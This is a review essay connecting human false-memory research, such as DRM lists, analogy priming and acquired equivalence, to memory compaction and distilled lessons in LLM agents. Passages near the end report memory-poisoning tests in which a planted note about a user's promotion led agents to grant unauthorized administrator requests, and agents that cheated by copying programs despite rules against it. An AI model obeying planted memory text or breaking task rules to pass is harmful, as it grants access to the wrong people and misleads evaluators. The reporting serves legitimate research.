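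In a remote-associates puzzle, the solver sees three words and looks for a fourth that goes with each of them. For *walking*, *beauty* and *over*, the answer is *sleep*. Someone who has just studied *snooze*, *doze*, *wake* and *rest*, and has wrongly recalled *sleep* among them, has an advantage in solving the puzzle. Howe, Garner and colleagues (2015) report in *Priming analogical reasoning with false memories* that earlier experiments found this benefit in both adults and children, but only when the person had falsely recalled the answer.

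Howe's group then tested analogies, such as "desert is to hot as arctic is to *cold*". Adults and children were each given nine to solve. For three, they had studied a list that contained the answer; for three, a list that suggested the answer without containing it; and for three, no list. Both age groups were faster when they had falsely remembered the answer as being on the list than in the other two conditions. Studying a list that contained the answer was no better than studying no list.

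Those analogies were easy because people can get from *arctic* to *cold* without any reasoning. For the 2015 experiments, Howe and colleagues therefore wrote analogies whose words rarely bring the answer to mind, such as "peace is to dove as courage is to *lion*". Twenty-five students heard four lists of 12 words and wrote down what they remembered of each. They then had up to a minute to solve each of eight analogies, half of which matched a list.

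The other two experiments used analogies in which the obvious association is wrong. The answer to "Fur is to bear as bark is to …" is *tree*, because bark covers a tree as fur covers a bear, but people also associate *bark* with *dog*. Fifty-six teenagers who had studied no lists picked the right answer from four options 68% of the time, taking about 10.5 seconds on average. Their most common mistake was picking the associated word, such as *dog*. In the last experiment, 46 young women solved ten such analogies after hearing lists for five of them.

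| | Falsely recalled the answer | Heard the list but did not recall the answer | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analogies (25 people): solved | 94% | 60% | 62% |
| Average time | 3.8 s | 9.1 s | 10.5 s |
| Misleading analogies (46 people): solved | 89% | 69% | 62% |
| Average time | 10.6 s | 11.9 s | 11.3 s |

The effects are large but come from few cases. The 25 students falsely recalled only 26% of the missing words, or about one word each, so the 94% is based on roughly 26 analogies.

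Participants showed no overall gain in speed on the misleading analogies. Howe and colleagues then divided them by how fast they were without a list, and found that the slow solvers took 11.6 seconds after a false memory, compared with 16.3 without a list. Some of this difference could come from how the group was chosen, since people picked for being slow on one set of problems tend to be less slow on another. But slow solvers who had heard the list without recalling the answer still took 15.5 seconds, so the selection probably explains only part of the gain.

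### Remembering a word or merely thinking of it

The experiments support claim B only if the false memory itself helped people solve the puzzle. A simpler explanation is that hearing *snooze* and *doze* makes *sleep* easier to think of, an effect psychologists call spreading activation. If *sleep* becomes active enough, a person is more likely to write it down in the memory test and to think of it when solving the puzzle. The false memory would then be only a sign of the activation that helped.

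Comparing people who did and did not recall the missing word can't separate these explanations, because the experimenters didn't control who recalled it. Howe and colleagues suggest that the unrecalled words were not active enough to help. People who recalled the word had also written it down a few minutes earlier, which might help even someone who knew that the word had not been on the list.

The comparison with true memories is more informative, and it goes against claim B. Someone who saw *cold* on a list can also remember seeing it. If that belief were what helped, true memories should have helped as much as false ones, but they brought no benefit in the earlier analogies. Howe and colleagues point out that people produce false memories themselves, whereas the experimenter supplies the true ones, and people remember what they produce better. Perhaps for the same reason, false memories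 were also more useful than true ones in the remote-associates puzzles after a week's delay. On this explanation, thinking of the word is what helps, and misremembering its source adds nothing.

Researchers could test this directly by asking some people to write down related words that they know were not on the list. If these people solved as many puzzles as people with false memories, the false belief would be unnecessary. Until someone finds that they solve fewer, these experiments support claim A better than claim B, since activating related words both helps with the puzzle and produces the error.

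### When the missing word is the wrong answer

Howe and colleagues chose only puzzles for which the missing word was the right answer. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, also included puzzles for which it was wrong. They had 150 students study six lists of ten related words and solve four anagrams after each list. One list included *flowerpot*, *shovel* and *seedling*, which all suggest *gardener*. One anagram that followed looked like a scrambled *gardener*, but its letters spelled *endanger*. After each answer, the students reported whether they had felt an "aha" moment, and an "aha" moment with a wrong answer counted as a false insight.

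| Solution to the anagram | Solved | False insights | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word on the list | 67% | 7–9% | 31 s |
| A related word not on the list | 53% | 7–9% | 25 s |
| An unrelated word | 45% | 7–9% | 43 s |
| An unrelated word scrambled to look like a related one | 15% | 37% | 36 s |

The anagrams used different words, so the words themselves may explain some of these differences. The misleading anagrams also looked like the wrong answer, so the list was not the only cause of the mistakes. Still, the same lists seem to have helped a little when a related word was the solution and did a lot of harm when it only looked like the solution. The strength of an insight gave students little warning that it was false. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the intensity of false insights at 5.8 on average and correct ones at 6.1.

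Students who had more false insights on the misleading anagrams also falsely recalled more of those wrong answers as list words, but the correlation was only .18. Even that may overstate the role of false memory. The recall test came after the anagrams, so a student who had just typed *gardener* as a solution could easily misremember it as a word from the list. An activated word seems able to help or hurt someone's reasoning whether or not they believe they saw it earlier.

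The value of this kind of activation therefore depends on how often a related idea is the right one. That may be fairly often in everyday life, but in a laboratory, experimenters can set the rate as they choose.

### Errors that follow a correct inference

The most direct support for Claim A comes from the experiments in Carpenter and Schacter's *Flexible Retrieval* (2017), in which people linked a man and a boy through a shared toy. Each experiment had 24 participants and 24 linked pairs of scenes.

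The researchers asked what colour the man's couch was and offered three answers: white, which was correct; brown, from the boy's scene; and grey, from neither scene. They counted an answer as a false memory if the person chose brown and also said it came from the man's scene or from both scenes. They asked these questions for half of the pairs before the inference test and for the other half after it. The table gives the share of answers that were false memories.

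| Conditions | Correct inference: asked before | Correct inference: asked after | Wrong inference: asked before | Wrong inference: asked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested after one day | 21% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Tested after two days | 22% | 28% | 25% | 22% |
| Two days, with 30 minutes between the inference and the later questions | 22% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Two days, with no test of the original person–toy pairs until the end | 19% | 26% | 23% | 23% |

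People did not reliably choose grey more often after a correct inference, so details had moved from one scene to the other in their memories, and the inference had not simply made those memories worse.

This is better evidence for claim A than a DRM list, because the benefit and the error appear in the same people and for the same scenes. But the experimenters couldn't assign people to make a correct inference, so the pairs people connected may have differed from the pairs they didn't. The questions asked before the inference only partly rule this out. The increase is also small, at five to seven percentage points.

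The participants made the inference while their memories were still relatively separate, and the extra confusion came afterward. This order weakens the idea that people have to distort their memories to generalize. The inference didn't depend on the error, which was a by-product, as claim A holds.

The link between inference and error may not hold for everyone. *Flexible Retrieval Mechanisms Supporting Successful Inference Produce False Memories*, a follow-up by Carpenter and Schacter (2018), found no such increase in errors in older adults. Where the link holds, it can affect decisions as well as memories. *False Memories, False Preferences* (2018), also by Carpenter and Schacter, examines how joining two episodes can lead people to transfer a reward from one to the other, which biases their later choices.

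### Connecting memories during learning or when a question comes up

Bowman, de Araujo Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and False Memory in an Acquired Equivalence Paradigm*, give an everyday example. Your friend Kyle, from New York, says he is spending the summer at the Jersey Shore. You assume that Brad, another New Yorker you know, might do the same. Later you may remember Brad telling you so, although he never did.

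You could have made this connection at either of two times. With integration at encoding, hearing that Brad is from New York reminds you of Kyle, and you store both friends in one combined memory. When someone later asks about Brad's holiday, you can answer quickly because you have already made the connection, but the combined memory may no longer record which friend said what.

With inference at retrieval, you store what each friend said separately and connect the memories only when a question comes up. You then go from Brad to New York, from New York to Kyle, and from Kyle to the Jersey Shore. This takes longer, but you can still tell that Kyle mentioned the beach and Brad did not. Inference also works better when the separate memories are accurate, so on this account generalizing and remembering detail can support each other.

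Psychologists test this with acquired equivalence, the tendency to treat two things as alike because they share an association. Participants learn that two faces go with the same scene and that one of the faces also goes with a second scene. The researchers then check whether participants also pair the other face with the second scene, a pairing they were not taught.

A 2008 study by Shohamy and Wagner supported integration at encoding. Participants made the untaught pairing 81% of the time, and those who made it most consistently were about as quick on untaught pairings as on taught ones. Hippocampal activity during learning, but not during the test, was related to how much participants generalized.

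Later studies have had trouble reproducing this. Houser and colleagues (2024) report in *Retrieval-based inference in the acquired equivalence paradigm* that de Araujo Sanchez and Zeithamova (2023) followed the 2008 procedure closely and added a test of false memory. Participants mostly knew that the untaught pairings were new, and those who generalized more did not have more false memories. Participants were also much slower on untaught pairings, even if they generalized a lot. However, they made the untaught pairing only about 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so there was little generalization that false memories could have accompanied.

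Houser and colleagues tested 107 students and again found no evidence of integration at encoding. At the start of the test, the students generalized no better than chance. One group improved later, but it could have been learning from repeatedly seeing the same faces and scenes together, so the result is also weak evidence for inference at retrieval. The study did not test for false memories.

### Generalizing without more false memories

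Bowman and colleagues got people to generalize more by making the two faces look alike. In their first experiment, 40 students made the untaught pairing 73% of the time when the faces shared features from a common photograph, and 44% of the time when they did not. False memories also increased, with the share of untaught pairings that students wrongly remembered as part of the training rising from 40% to 58%.

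Two more experiments, with 37 and 33 people, varied how much of the common photograph each face contained. People could not tell the most similar faces apart, so Bowman and colleagues excluded them. Among the rest, people generalized most when the common photograph made up half of each face, but their false memories did not reliably increase. In the last experiment, people made the untaught pairing for these faces 86% of the time, almost as often as they correctly remembered what they had been taught (87%).

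These results are compatible with generalization that leaves memory intact, but they don't establish it. The difference between the effect on generalization and the effect on false memory was not statistically significant in any of the three experiments. In the second, false memories were somewhat more common for the half-shared faces than for the least similar ones (53% versus 42%). There is also no correct answer for the untaught pairing, because the researchers never decided where the second person goes on holiday. These studies therefore measure how willing people are to generalize, and whether generalizing helps depends on the situation.

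*Conceptual relatedness promotes memory generalization at the cost of detailed recollection* (2023) found evidence of a trade-off. People generalized more between related objects, but were also more likely to mistake similar new objects for ones they had studied. The experiment doesn't show that generalizing caused these mistakes, because relatedness could have caused both effects separately by making the objects easier to connect and easier to confuse.

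If generalizing well required distorted memories, we might expect people who generalize well to have more false memories. Warner, Frank and colleagues (2026) tested this with 202 people in *Examining memory specificity and generalization contributions to false recall in DRM paradigm*. They combined four measures of generalization, including acquired equivalence and sorting new faces into families. They also used four measures of memory for detail, including one that required telling a studied picture of a hammer from a picture of a different hammer. Participants also studied five DRM lists and falsely recalled an average of 2.1 of the five missing words.

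People who generalized better falsely recalled slightly fewer of the missing words, with a correlation of −.15. This relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for memory for detail. People with better memory for detail had fewer false memories. Good generalizers also recalled more of the words that were on the lists, even among people with equally good memory for detail. Understanding what the words on a list had in common seems to have helped them remember those words.

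This is strong evidence against a general trade-off between people, but it doesn't contradict Carpenter and Schacter. A good generalizer may also be good at rejecting words that merely fit the theme, which would hide a link between generalizing and false memory. Warner and colleagues also note that the errors in Carpenter and Schacter's experiments appeared only after people had been tested on the inference, and may not come from lasting differences in ability. They also cite some evidence for a trade-off. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a low area at the front of the brain, are poor at inference and have fewer false memories, while people who score well on tests of creative thinking tend to have more.

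On balance, distortion seems to be a common side effect of the way people generalize, but not a requirement for generalizing. People sometimes confuse two memories after connecting them, but they often generalize without any measurable increase in false memories. This is consistent with Schacter's claim that useful processes produce errors, but there is little support for the stronger idea that people could not have the benefits without the errors.

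### An agent that keeps its log and infers on demand

These findings seem puzzling because inference at retrieval is supposed to keep memories separate, yet Carpenter and Schacter's participants made their errors because of what they did at retrieval. Carpenter and Schacter suggest that recalling two scenes to connect them leaves both memories open to change, so details of one can end up in the other.

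An agent that keeps its full log can draw an inference from two entries without changing either, because reading a log file doesn't alter it. Suppose the agent in the online-shop session finds one log entry showing that double charges follow a 30-second timeout, and another showing that `retry.py` resends any charge that gets no reply. It can infer that `retry.py` causes the double charges. If this proves wrong, it can go back to the two entries and reconsider.

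A summary written before anyone asks about the cause has to work more like integration at encoding. It might include the line "Logs show that `retry.py` causes duplicate charges", which lets the agent answer quickly but presents an inference as something the logs recorded. It might also omit one of the entries, leaving the agent unable to make the connection.

Inferring on demand takes longer. In Carpenter and Schacter's first experiment, participants took about 4.4 seconds to connect two people, compared with 3.3 seconds to recall a pairing they had studied. An agent would have to search its log and put the relevant entries back into its context, using some of the space that compaction saved. It would also have to know what to look for, and agents seldom reopen archived material even when they can.

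Better cues might help with the search. In *The effects of episodic context on memory integration* (2024), people were better at connecting events that had shared a setting if they saw that setting again during the test. A harness could similarly return a log entry with the messages around it, though whether this would help an agent make connections is untested.

The agent also has to store its conclusion. If it writes "`retry.py` causes the double charges" among its observations, a later compaction may turn the inference into an observation, much as Bowman and colleagues' participants remembered being taught pairings they had only inferred. The agent can reduce this risk by marking the conclusion as an inference and listing the log entries behind it, but the next summarizer has to keep the label and the references.

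## Lessons and skills distilled from agents' past runs

An agent can also carry conclusions from one task to the next. After fixing double charges in several online shops, it might store the lesson "check whether a timeout makes the program resend the charge". A stored lesson can be a sentence like this, a longer procedure or a piece of code, and developers often call the longer forms skills. Most systems make and use them in five steps:

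1. The agent attempts a task, and the harness saves the trajectory.
2. A test, or a language model acting as judge, decides whether the attempt succeeded.
3. A model reads the trajectory and writes down what might help with similar tasks.
4. The harness adds the text to a store.
5. When a new task arrives, the harness finds the most relevant lessons and puts them in the context.

Distilling lessons from past runs is closer than compaction to the generalizing Schacter has in mind, because the lessons are for tasks the agent hasn't seen. Researchers can test whether the generalizing helps by giving the agent the original trajectories instead of the lessons.

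### Lessons compared with the runs behind them

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) made this comparison with three open-weight models. The agents trained for ten rounds in text-based simulations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments. They then attempted new tasks of the same kinds, with the same context limit for every type of memory. The table gives averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

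| What the agent had from earlier runs | New tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Stored lessons | 49.0% |
| Stored lessons and trajectories | 49.3% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Trajectories, often turned into advice for the current task that is then discarded | 59.9% |

Stored lessons beat having no memory in all nine combinations, but they did worse than the trajectories in seven. The best system waited until it knew the task before generalizing from past runs. It could also choose to use the trajectories directly, which may explain part of its lead. In a further test, the agent also stored this kind of advice for later tasks, and its success rate fell in all four settings, from 54.7% to 26.7% in the worst case and from 96.0% to 92.7% in the mildest.

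Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, found a similar advantage for advice written on demand. Their tasks reused the procedure of an earlier run but changed details such as names, files and dates. Agents solved 51.6% of the tasks with the full trajectory of a past run. With a note on which steps still applied and which values to look up again, they solved 62.3% and used about half as many tokens. The full trajectory helped much less when it was long or many details had changed.

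For plain facts, the original record was much more useful than a summary or lesson written in advance. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave a model records of web pages that an agent had visited, either in their original form, as a summary or as a structured lesson. They padded the context so that every version had the same length. On questions whose answer was in the record, the original raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, the summary by 4 and the lesson by 1. Even the original records made no measurable difference on two coding benchmarks, so this result may not extend to other kinds of work.

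### ReasoningBank

The basic designs date from 2023. In *Generative Agents*, characters in a simulated town drew general reflections from records of their observations. Reflexion turned feedback on a task into written reflections, and ExpeL drew insights from training tasks and recalled them alongside similar past runs, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026). Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft, wrote skills as code and stored them only after they worked in the game. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, suggests that such automatic checks are crucial when agents write their own skills.

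*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) extracts strategies from an agent's successful runs and mistakes to avoid from its failed ones. A language model judges whether a run succeeded, because the agent has no answer key. Each lesson is stored with a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation.

The main test was WebArena, a set of tasks on working websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The table gives the share of tasks solved. "Workflows" are routines that another method extracts from successful runs.

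| Model | No memory | Trajectories | Workflows | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

ReasoningBank also raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved from 34.2% to 38.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 54.0% to 57.4% with Pro.

Here lessons did better than trajectories, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found. This may be because web pages make trajectories long, and Li and colleagues found that directly reusing long trajectories works poorly. The trajectory method also stored only successful runs, but that explains little of the gap. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank solved 46.5% when it too learned only from successes, compared with 40.6% for trajectories.

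### Agentic Context Engineering and context collapse

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that models do better with long, detailed notes than with concise ones. Their method, ACE, keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each with counts of how often it helped or harmed. After a task, one model call draws lessons from the attempt and another turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole text.

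Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, has a model rewrite all of its notes after each task. In a run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps such as email, the notes had reached 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote them as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes. The ACE paper calls this context collapse. It reports only one case in detail, so it's unclear how often this happens, but compaction could fail in the same way.

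With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while putting past examples directly in the context raised it only to 46.0%. ACE still reached 57.2% without the correct answers, because the agent could see whether its code ran. ACE was less reliable without such feedback, and it lowered accuracy in labelling financial documents from 70.7% to 67.3% when it learned as it went along without correct answers.

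### Repeated rewriting

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when an agent keeps updating its lessons. They started with 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, all of which GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. The model then updated its lessons after each puzzle, with access to the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead drew lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved 100%.

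Some later decline was likely because the puzzles were ones the model had just solved, and a few of those successes may have been lucky. But the drop also appeared in ten repeated runs on a broader set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

Another experiment separated the possible causes by limiting what the model could do when it updated its lessons.

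| How the agent updates its memory | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never rewrites them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the trajectories and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Rewriting the lessons made results worse, and so did showing the model its old lessons, probably because it built on earlier mistakes. Even the best way of writing lessons lost something that the trajectories kept. A harness that compacts the same session several times is closest to the first row, because each new summary rewrites the previous one.

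The problem also occurs with stronger models. When a coding agent could manage its own memory freely, its accuracy rose and then fell with each of four recent models. With GPT-5.5, accuracy rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. With Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, still better than without memory.

### New tasks and repeated tasks

Wang and colleagues measured gains on new tasks that closely resembled the training tasks. ReasoningBank's gains seem to shrink as tasks become less familiar. On the 29 WebArena tasks involving several websites, it helped each model solve only one or two more. On another benchmark, Mind2Web, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate in unfamiliar domains from 1.0% to 1.6%.

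Lessons from failures often help only with the task that produced them. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn from failed runs alone. The agents could then solve some of the tasks they had failed, but they improved little on new ones, even after 800 training tasks in one environment. When the researchers kept only lessons that people had checked and found correct, agents in four of five configurations still did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more.

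Too narrow a set of examples causes a similar problem. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave an agent one type of puzzle, its lessons still worked on exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

Skills can clearly help an agent, but a model can't be relied on to write good ones. In *SkillAxe* (2026), a library that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from training tasks raised an Excel agent's pass rate from 16% to 52%. In *SkillsBench* (2026), however, skills that agents wrote for a fresh session to use lowered pass rates by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points, while curated skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

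Adapting a skill to the task may help too. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that finding and refining relevant skills raised Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 57.7% to 65.5%.

### Lessons that are wrong or no longer true

A lesson can be wrong because the agent misunderstood the run. ReasoningBank's judge was right about success only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, although ReasoningBank performed similarly with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. Zhao and colleagues found more serious problems when ReasoningBank had only failures to learn from and nobody told the model that they were failures. With Qwen3.5-27B on household tasks, 41.3% of the updates they reviewed presented something that had contributed to the failure as good practice. In 32.6%, a statement lost its conditions or became more certain than was justified.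 For example, "Go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page".

A bad lesson may return after it is deleted, because if an agent followed it, the agent's trajectory will show the bad practice and a model may extract the same lesson again. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their evidence is only correlational, but the mechanism is plausible. Trajectories can also spread errors even when no lessons are extracted from them. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a driving agent's performance dropped quickly when researchers added noise to its stored runs.

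Even a correct lesson can fail on the next task. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) describes an example from a set of games that come without instructions. In one game, a control worked in one direction on level 4 and in the opposite direction on level 5. An agent that had hard-coded the level 4 direction in its script had a rule that was right for every move on that level and wrong on the next. More practice on level 4 would only have made the rule look more reliable. The successful repair was to make the direction an input that the agent had to supply for each level, which in effect turned the lesson into an instruction to find out which way the control works.

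Across seven runs, the agent in this study abandoned 74% of the scripts it had written before moving to a new level. When it rewrote a script, it tended to keep the rules of the game and replace the details of the level. Discarding material was safe because the harness kept a complete log, which the agent could search to reconstruct anything it had thrown away.

Specific lessons can also mislead an agent. *STRATA* (2026) describes a science task that an agent solved without memory. With a memory system called Hermes, the agent retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with the opposite goal, followed it exactly and scored −100. General advice was safer but helped less. Adding links to warn the agent about such opposites raised the average score on the benchmark from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

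Stored facts can also go out of date. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle this, using 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with a fact the agent has stored. Models often accepted questions that assumed the old fact. They also struggled to see when one change made other memories doubtful. For example, if a user mentions moving to another city, the agent should stop assuming that they go to the same gym.

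### Claim A in agents

Claim A requires that abstraction both helps agents and increases their errors, and there is evidence for each. Agents with stored lessons did better than agents without memory in all of Wang and colleagues' settings. Zhang and colleagues found that when the model abstracted lessons, it dropped the conditions under which they held, so lessons from one kind of household task misled agents on a similar kind. A lesson without conditions applies to more tasks, including some where it is wrong. These findings give claim A some support, though beyond a certain point more abstraction brought more errors and less benefit.

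However, Schacter's defence also assumes that no better design exists. This assumption is easier to test in agents than in humans, because researchers can redesign an agent's memory. Agents solved more new tasks with advice written on demand from saved trajectories than with stored lessons. In these agents, at least, the errors that come from storing lessons are partly avoidable.

The success of lessons is also a poor argument for discarding the record of an unfinished task. A lesson gives an agent extra information at the start of a new task, and the agent can usually manage without it. The old task's order numbers, half-finished edits and permissions rarely matter by then, but while that task is under way, the next step may depend on any of them. "Ask before editing billing code" could be an excellent lesson from the online-shop session, but the agent could not learn from it that the user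 had already approved changes to `retry.py`.

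## The seven sins as a classification of compaction failures

Schacter devised the seven sins to classify human memory errors, but they also seem to describe much of what goes wrong in summaries and stored lessons. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) applies them to ordinary computer storage, comparing blocking to a read request that times out and misattribution to a corrupted index. Such matches are easy to find, because anything that stores information can lose it, mislabel it or keep it too long. The matches matter more if the failures also have similar causes, because then a remedy or a defence that works for people might also work for agents.

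### Three kinds of forgetting

An agent's closest equivalent to transience, or forgetting over time, is losing a detail over several summaries. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) put 20 unusual project rules into a simulated conversation, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. The share that survived fell from 91% after one compaction to 46% after three.

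The causes differ, though. Human memories fade gradually, and recalling one makes it last longer. Schacter describes people with exceptional memory for their own lives who remember no more than others about the past week, but much more about events from a month or ten years ago. They keep going over their past, which probably explains part of the difference.

Text in a context window doesn't fade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could look up any of 7,000 facts without a mistake when they filled 97.5% of its window. Facts are lost all at once, when the summarizer runs, and they can include ones the agent has only just learned. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a web-research run in which a summary made partway through the reasoning dropped four facts the agent had already verified, so it had to guess. Repeating a fact in each new summary doesn't strengthen it, since every rewrite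 is another chance to drop it.

Models can sometimes tell that something is missing when they are asked about it directly. Zahn and Chana had Claude condense 2,000 facts about drugs into about 3,000 characters. From the summary, it answered 40% of their questions correctly, said it lacked the information for the other 60%, and never invented an answer. (The 40% probably reflects which facts they asked about, since only about 55 of the facts as originally worded would fit in 3,000 characters.) But when the project rules disappeared, the model carried on confidently and broke them, because nothing prompts an agent to ask about a rule it no longer has.

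Absent-mindedness is a breakdown between attention and memory. People fail to store something because they aren't paying attention, or forget to do something they had planned when the time comes. Schacter gives the example of parents who leave a baby in a hot car, usually after a change of routine and with nothing in view to remind them.

An agent can likewise have a warning in its context and not act on it. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) gave agents a stored note that overstated a user's access rights. Marking the note as unverified reduced the share of requests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted from 77% to 18%, but two older models still granted 77%. All five models stopped granting access when told that the note must not be trusted. They could evidently use the text around the note, so inattention does not seem to explain the failures. Instead, some models gave a label much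 less weight than an instruction.

Agents can also ignore a rule without any compaction. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, with rules against copying the original. The agents that cheated began before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context. They may not have overlooked the rules, so absent-mindedness is only an analogy here.

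Blocking is a temporary failure to retrieve something still in memory, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Often a similar but wrong name keeps coming to mind. Zahn and Chana found a close parallel in similarity search, which finds stored text by comparing numerical representations of its meaning. Their database contained near-identical facts, such as how strongly one cancer drug inhibits each of two proteins. The search ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time, no better than picking at random among the similar ones. Looking facts up by an exact key raised this to 100%.

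Similar items compete with the right one in both human memory and a search index. Human memory also seems to suppress the competing items, which a search index doesn't do. A search can also return a poor match that omits a condition the system has stored. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a system had stored that Amara writes postcards to her old teacher only from her hometown. The search returned a vaguer note about "certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" when asked whether she would write from a distant resort.

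An agent that never opens its saved log does not have a blocked memory, because a person with a blocked memory is trying to remember and usually knows that something is missing. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and gave its location in the summary. Agents did no better than with the summary alone, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score for replicating research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The scores can't show whether agents left the file unopened or read it without benefit, but other experiments have found that agents rarely reopen archived text.

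### Misattribution and authority collapse

Misattribution means assigning a memory to the wrong source. Schacter tells of a rape victim who identified the psychologist Donald Thomson as her attacker. Thomson was giving a live television interview at the time, and she had been watching it just before the attack.

Something similar happens when a summary records a guess as a fact. In Kwon's tests, two memory products, Mem0 and LangMem, always turned a casual remark that Alice had been promoted into a flat statement that she was an administrator, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Agents granted 81% of requests when a note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator, and adding a forged official source made no difference. When the note said she was "probably" one, they granted between 0% and 40%, depending on the model.

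Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call a broader version of this failure "authority collapse". It occurs during consolidation, when a model rewrites a conversation as separate memories. The model keeps a claim but drops the limits on how the agent may use it. For example, an agent has grounds to update a user's profile if the user mentions living in Seattle, but not if a third party reports it. Both statements can end up in memory as "The user lives in Seattle".

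Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. Both conversations in a pair had the same claim and the same later task, but the claim came from the user in one and from a source that did not permit the later use in the other. They tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other avoided it only by storing none of the unauthorized claims.

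On average, the models omitted 74% of the unauthorized claims, kept 8% with their limits and kept 18% without them. They therefore dropped the limits from about two-thirds of the claims they kept. Low rates of collapse could be misleading. When Zhan and colleagues told the models to keep the claim, the share stored without limits rose from 22% to 56%. Also telling them to preserve the speaker and any uncertainty reduced that share to 10%.

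Agents could not make up for the missing limits later. When a memory lacked its source, they took the action in 50.3% of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of cases where the user had authorized it. Keeping the source in the text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%, much as Kwon's "unverified" label often failed. A separate label stating what each memory could authorize worked far better. In a test of the whole process with automatically assigned labels, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while completion of authorized tasks stayed at about 40%.

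Of the seven sins, misattribution seems the most likely to have the same mechanism in people and summarizers. Both tend to retain what they learned more reliably than where it came from, and both may then treat it as better founded than it is. But a person may never have stored the source, whereas the source is available to a summarizer because the history marks each message as coming from the user, the model or a tool. These experiments concern memories kept for later tasks rather than compaction summaries, which involve the same kind of rewriting but may have different error rates.

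### Suggestibility, bias and persistence

Suggestibility means taking on memories that other people suggest. In one experiment Schacter describes, researchers asked students about spilling a punch bowl at a wedding as children, which had never happened. By the third interview, 38% of those who had tried to picture the incident reported at least a partial memory of it, compared with 12% of those who had only thought about it.

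In agents, the counterpart occurs when a summary turns text from a web page into an instruction. A page might advise running an installer with administrator rights, and the summary might then list this advice among the user's rules. Zhan and colleagues tested seven kinds of change, including this one from an outside procedure to a standing rule. An attacker can exploit it. In Kwon's tests, one planted sentence about Alice's promotion led agents to grant every request that an administrator could make.

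The students seem to have built their false memories partly by imagining the event, whereas a summarizer can create one just by failing to record who wrote the text. In agents, suggestibility is therefore misattribution of text written by an outside author. A label that records the source can guard against both. Preserving the original wording helps only when the writer expressed honest uncertainty, because an attacker can state a lie confidently.

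Bias occurs when present knowledge, beliefs and feelings distort memories of the past, as when people remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were. An agent writing a summary could similarly change its earlier reasoning to fit its present plan. If the agent in the online-shop session now blames time zones for the failing tests, it might write that the earlier freezes pointed to time zones too, although it had not concluded this at the time.

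Semenov and Dorofeev argue that prose summaries turn reasoning into a narrative and erase the record an agent would need to revisit it. Salle and colleagues suspect that models favour information needed to continue the task. Both ideas are plausible, but neither is a measurement of bias, so the comparison with bias in human memory is only an analogy for now. Salle and colleagues also checked summaries of real coding sessions against 269 user instructions and found only three that the summary contradicted, so outright reversals seem rare, at least for instructions. Researchers could test for bias in reasoning by giving a summarizer the same early history with two different current plans and checking whether its account of the early work changes.

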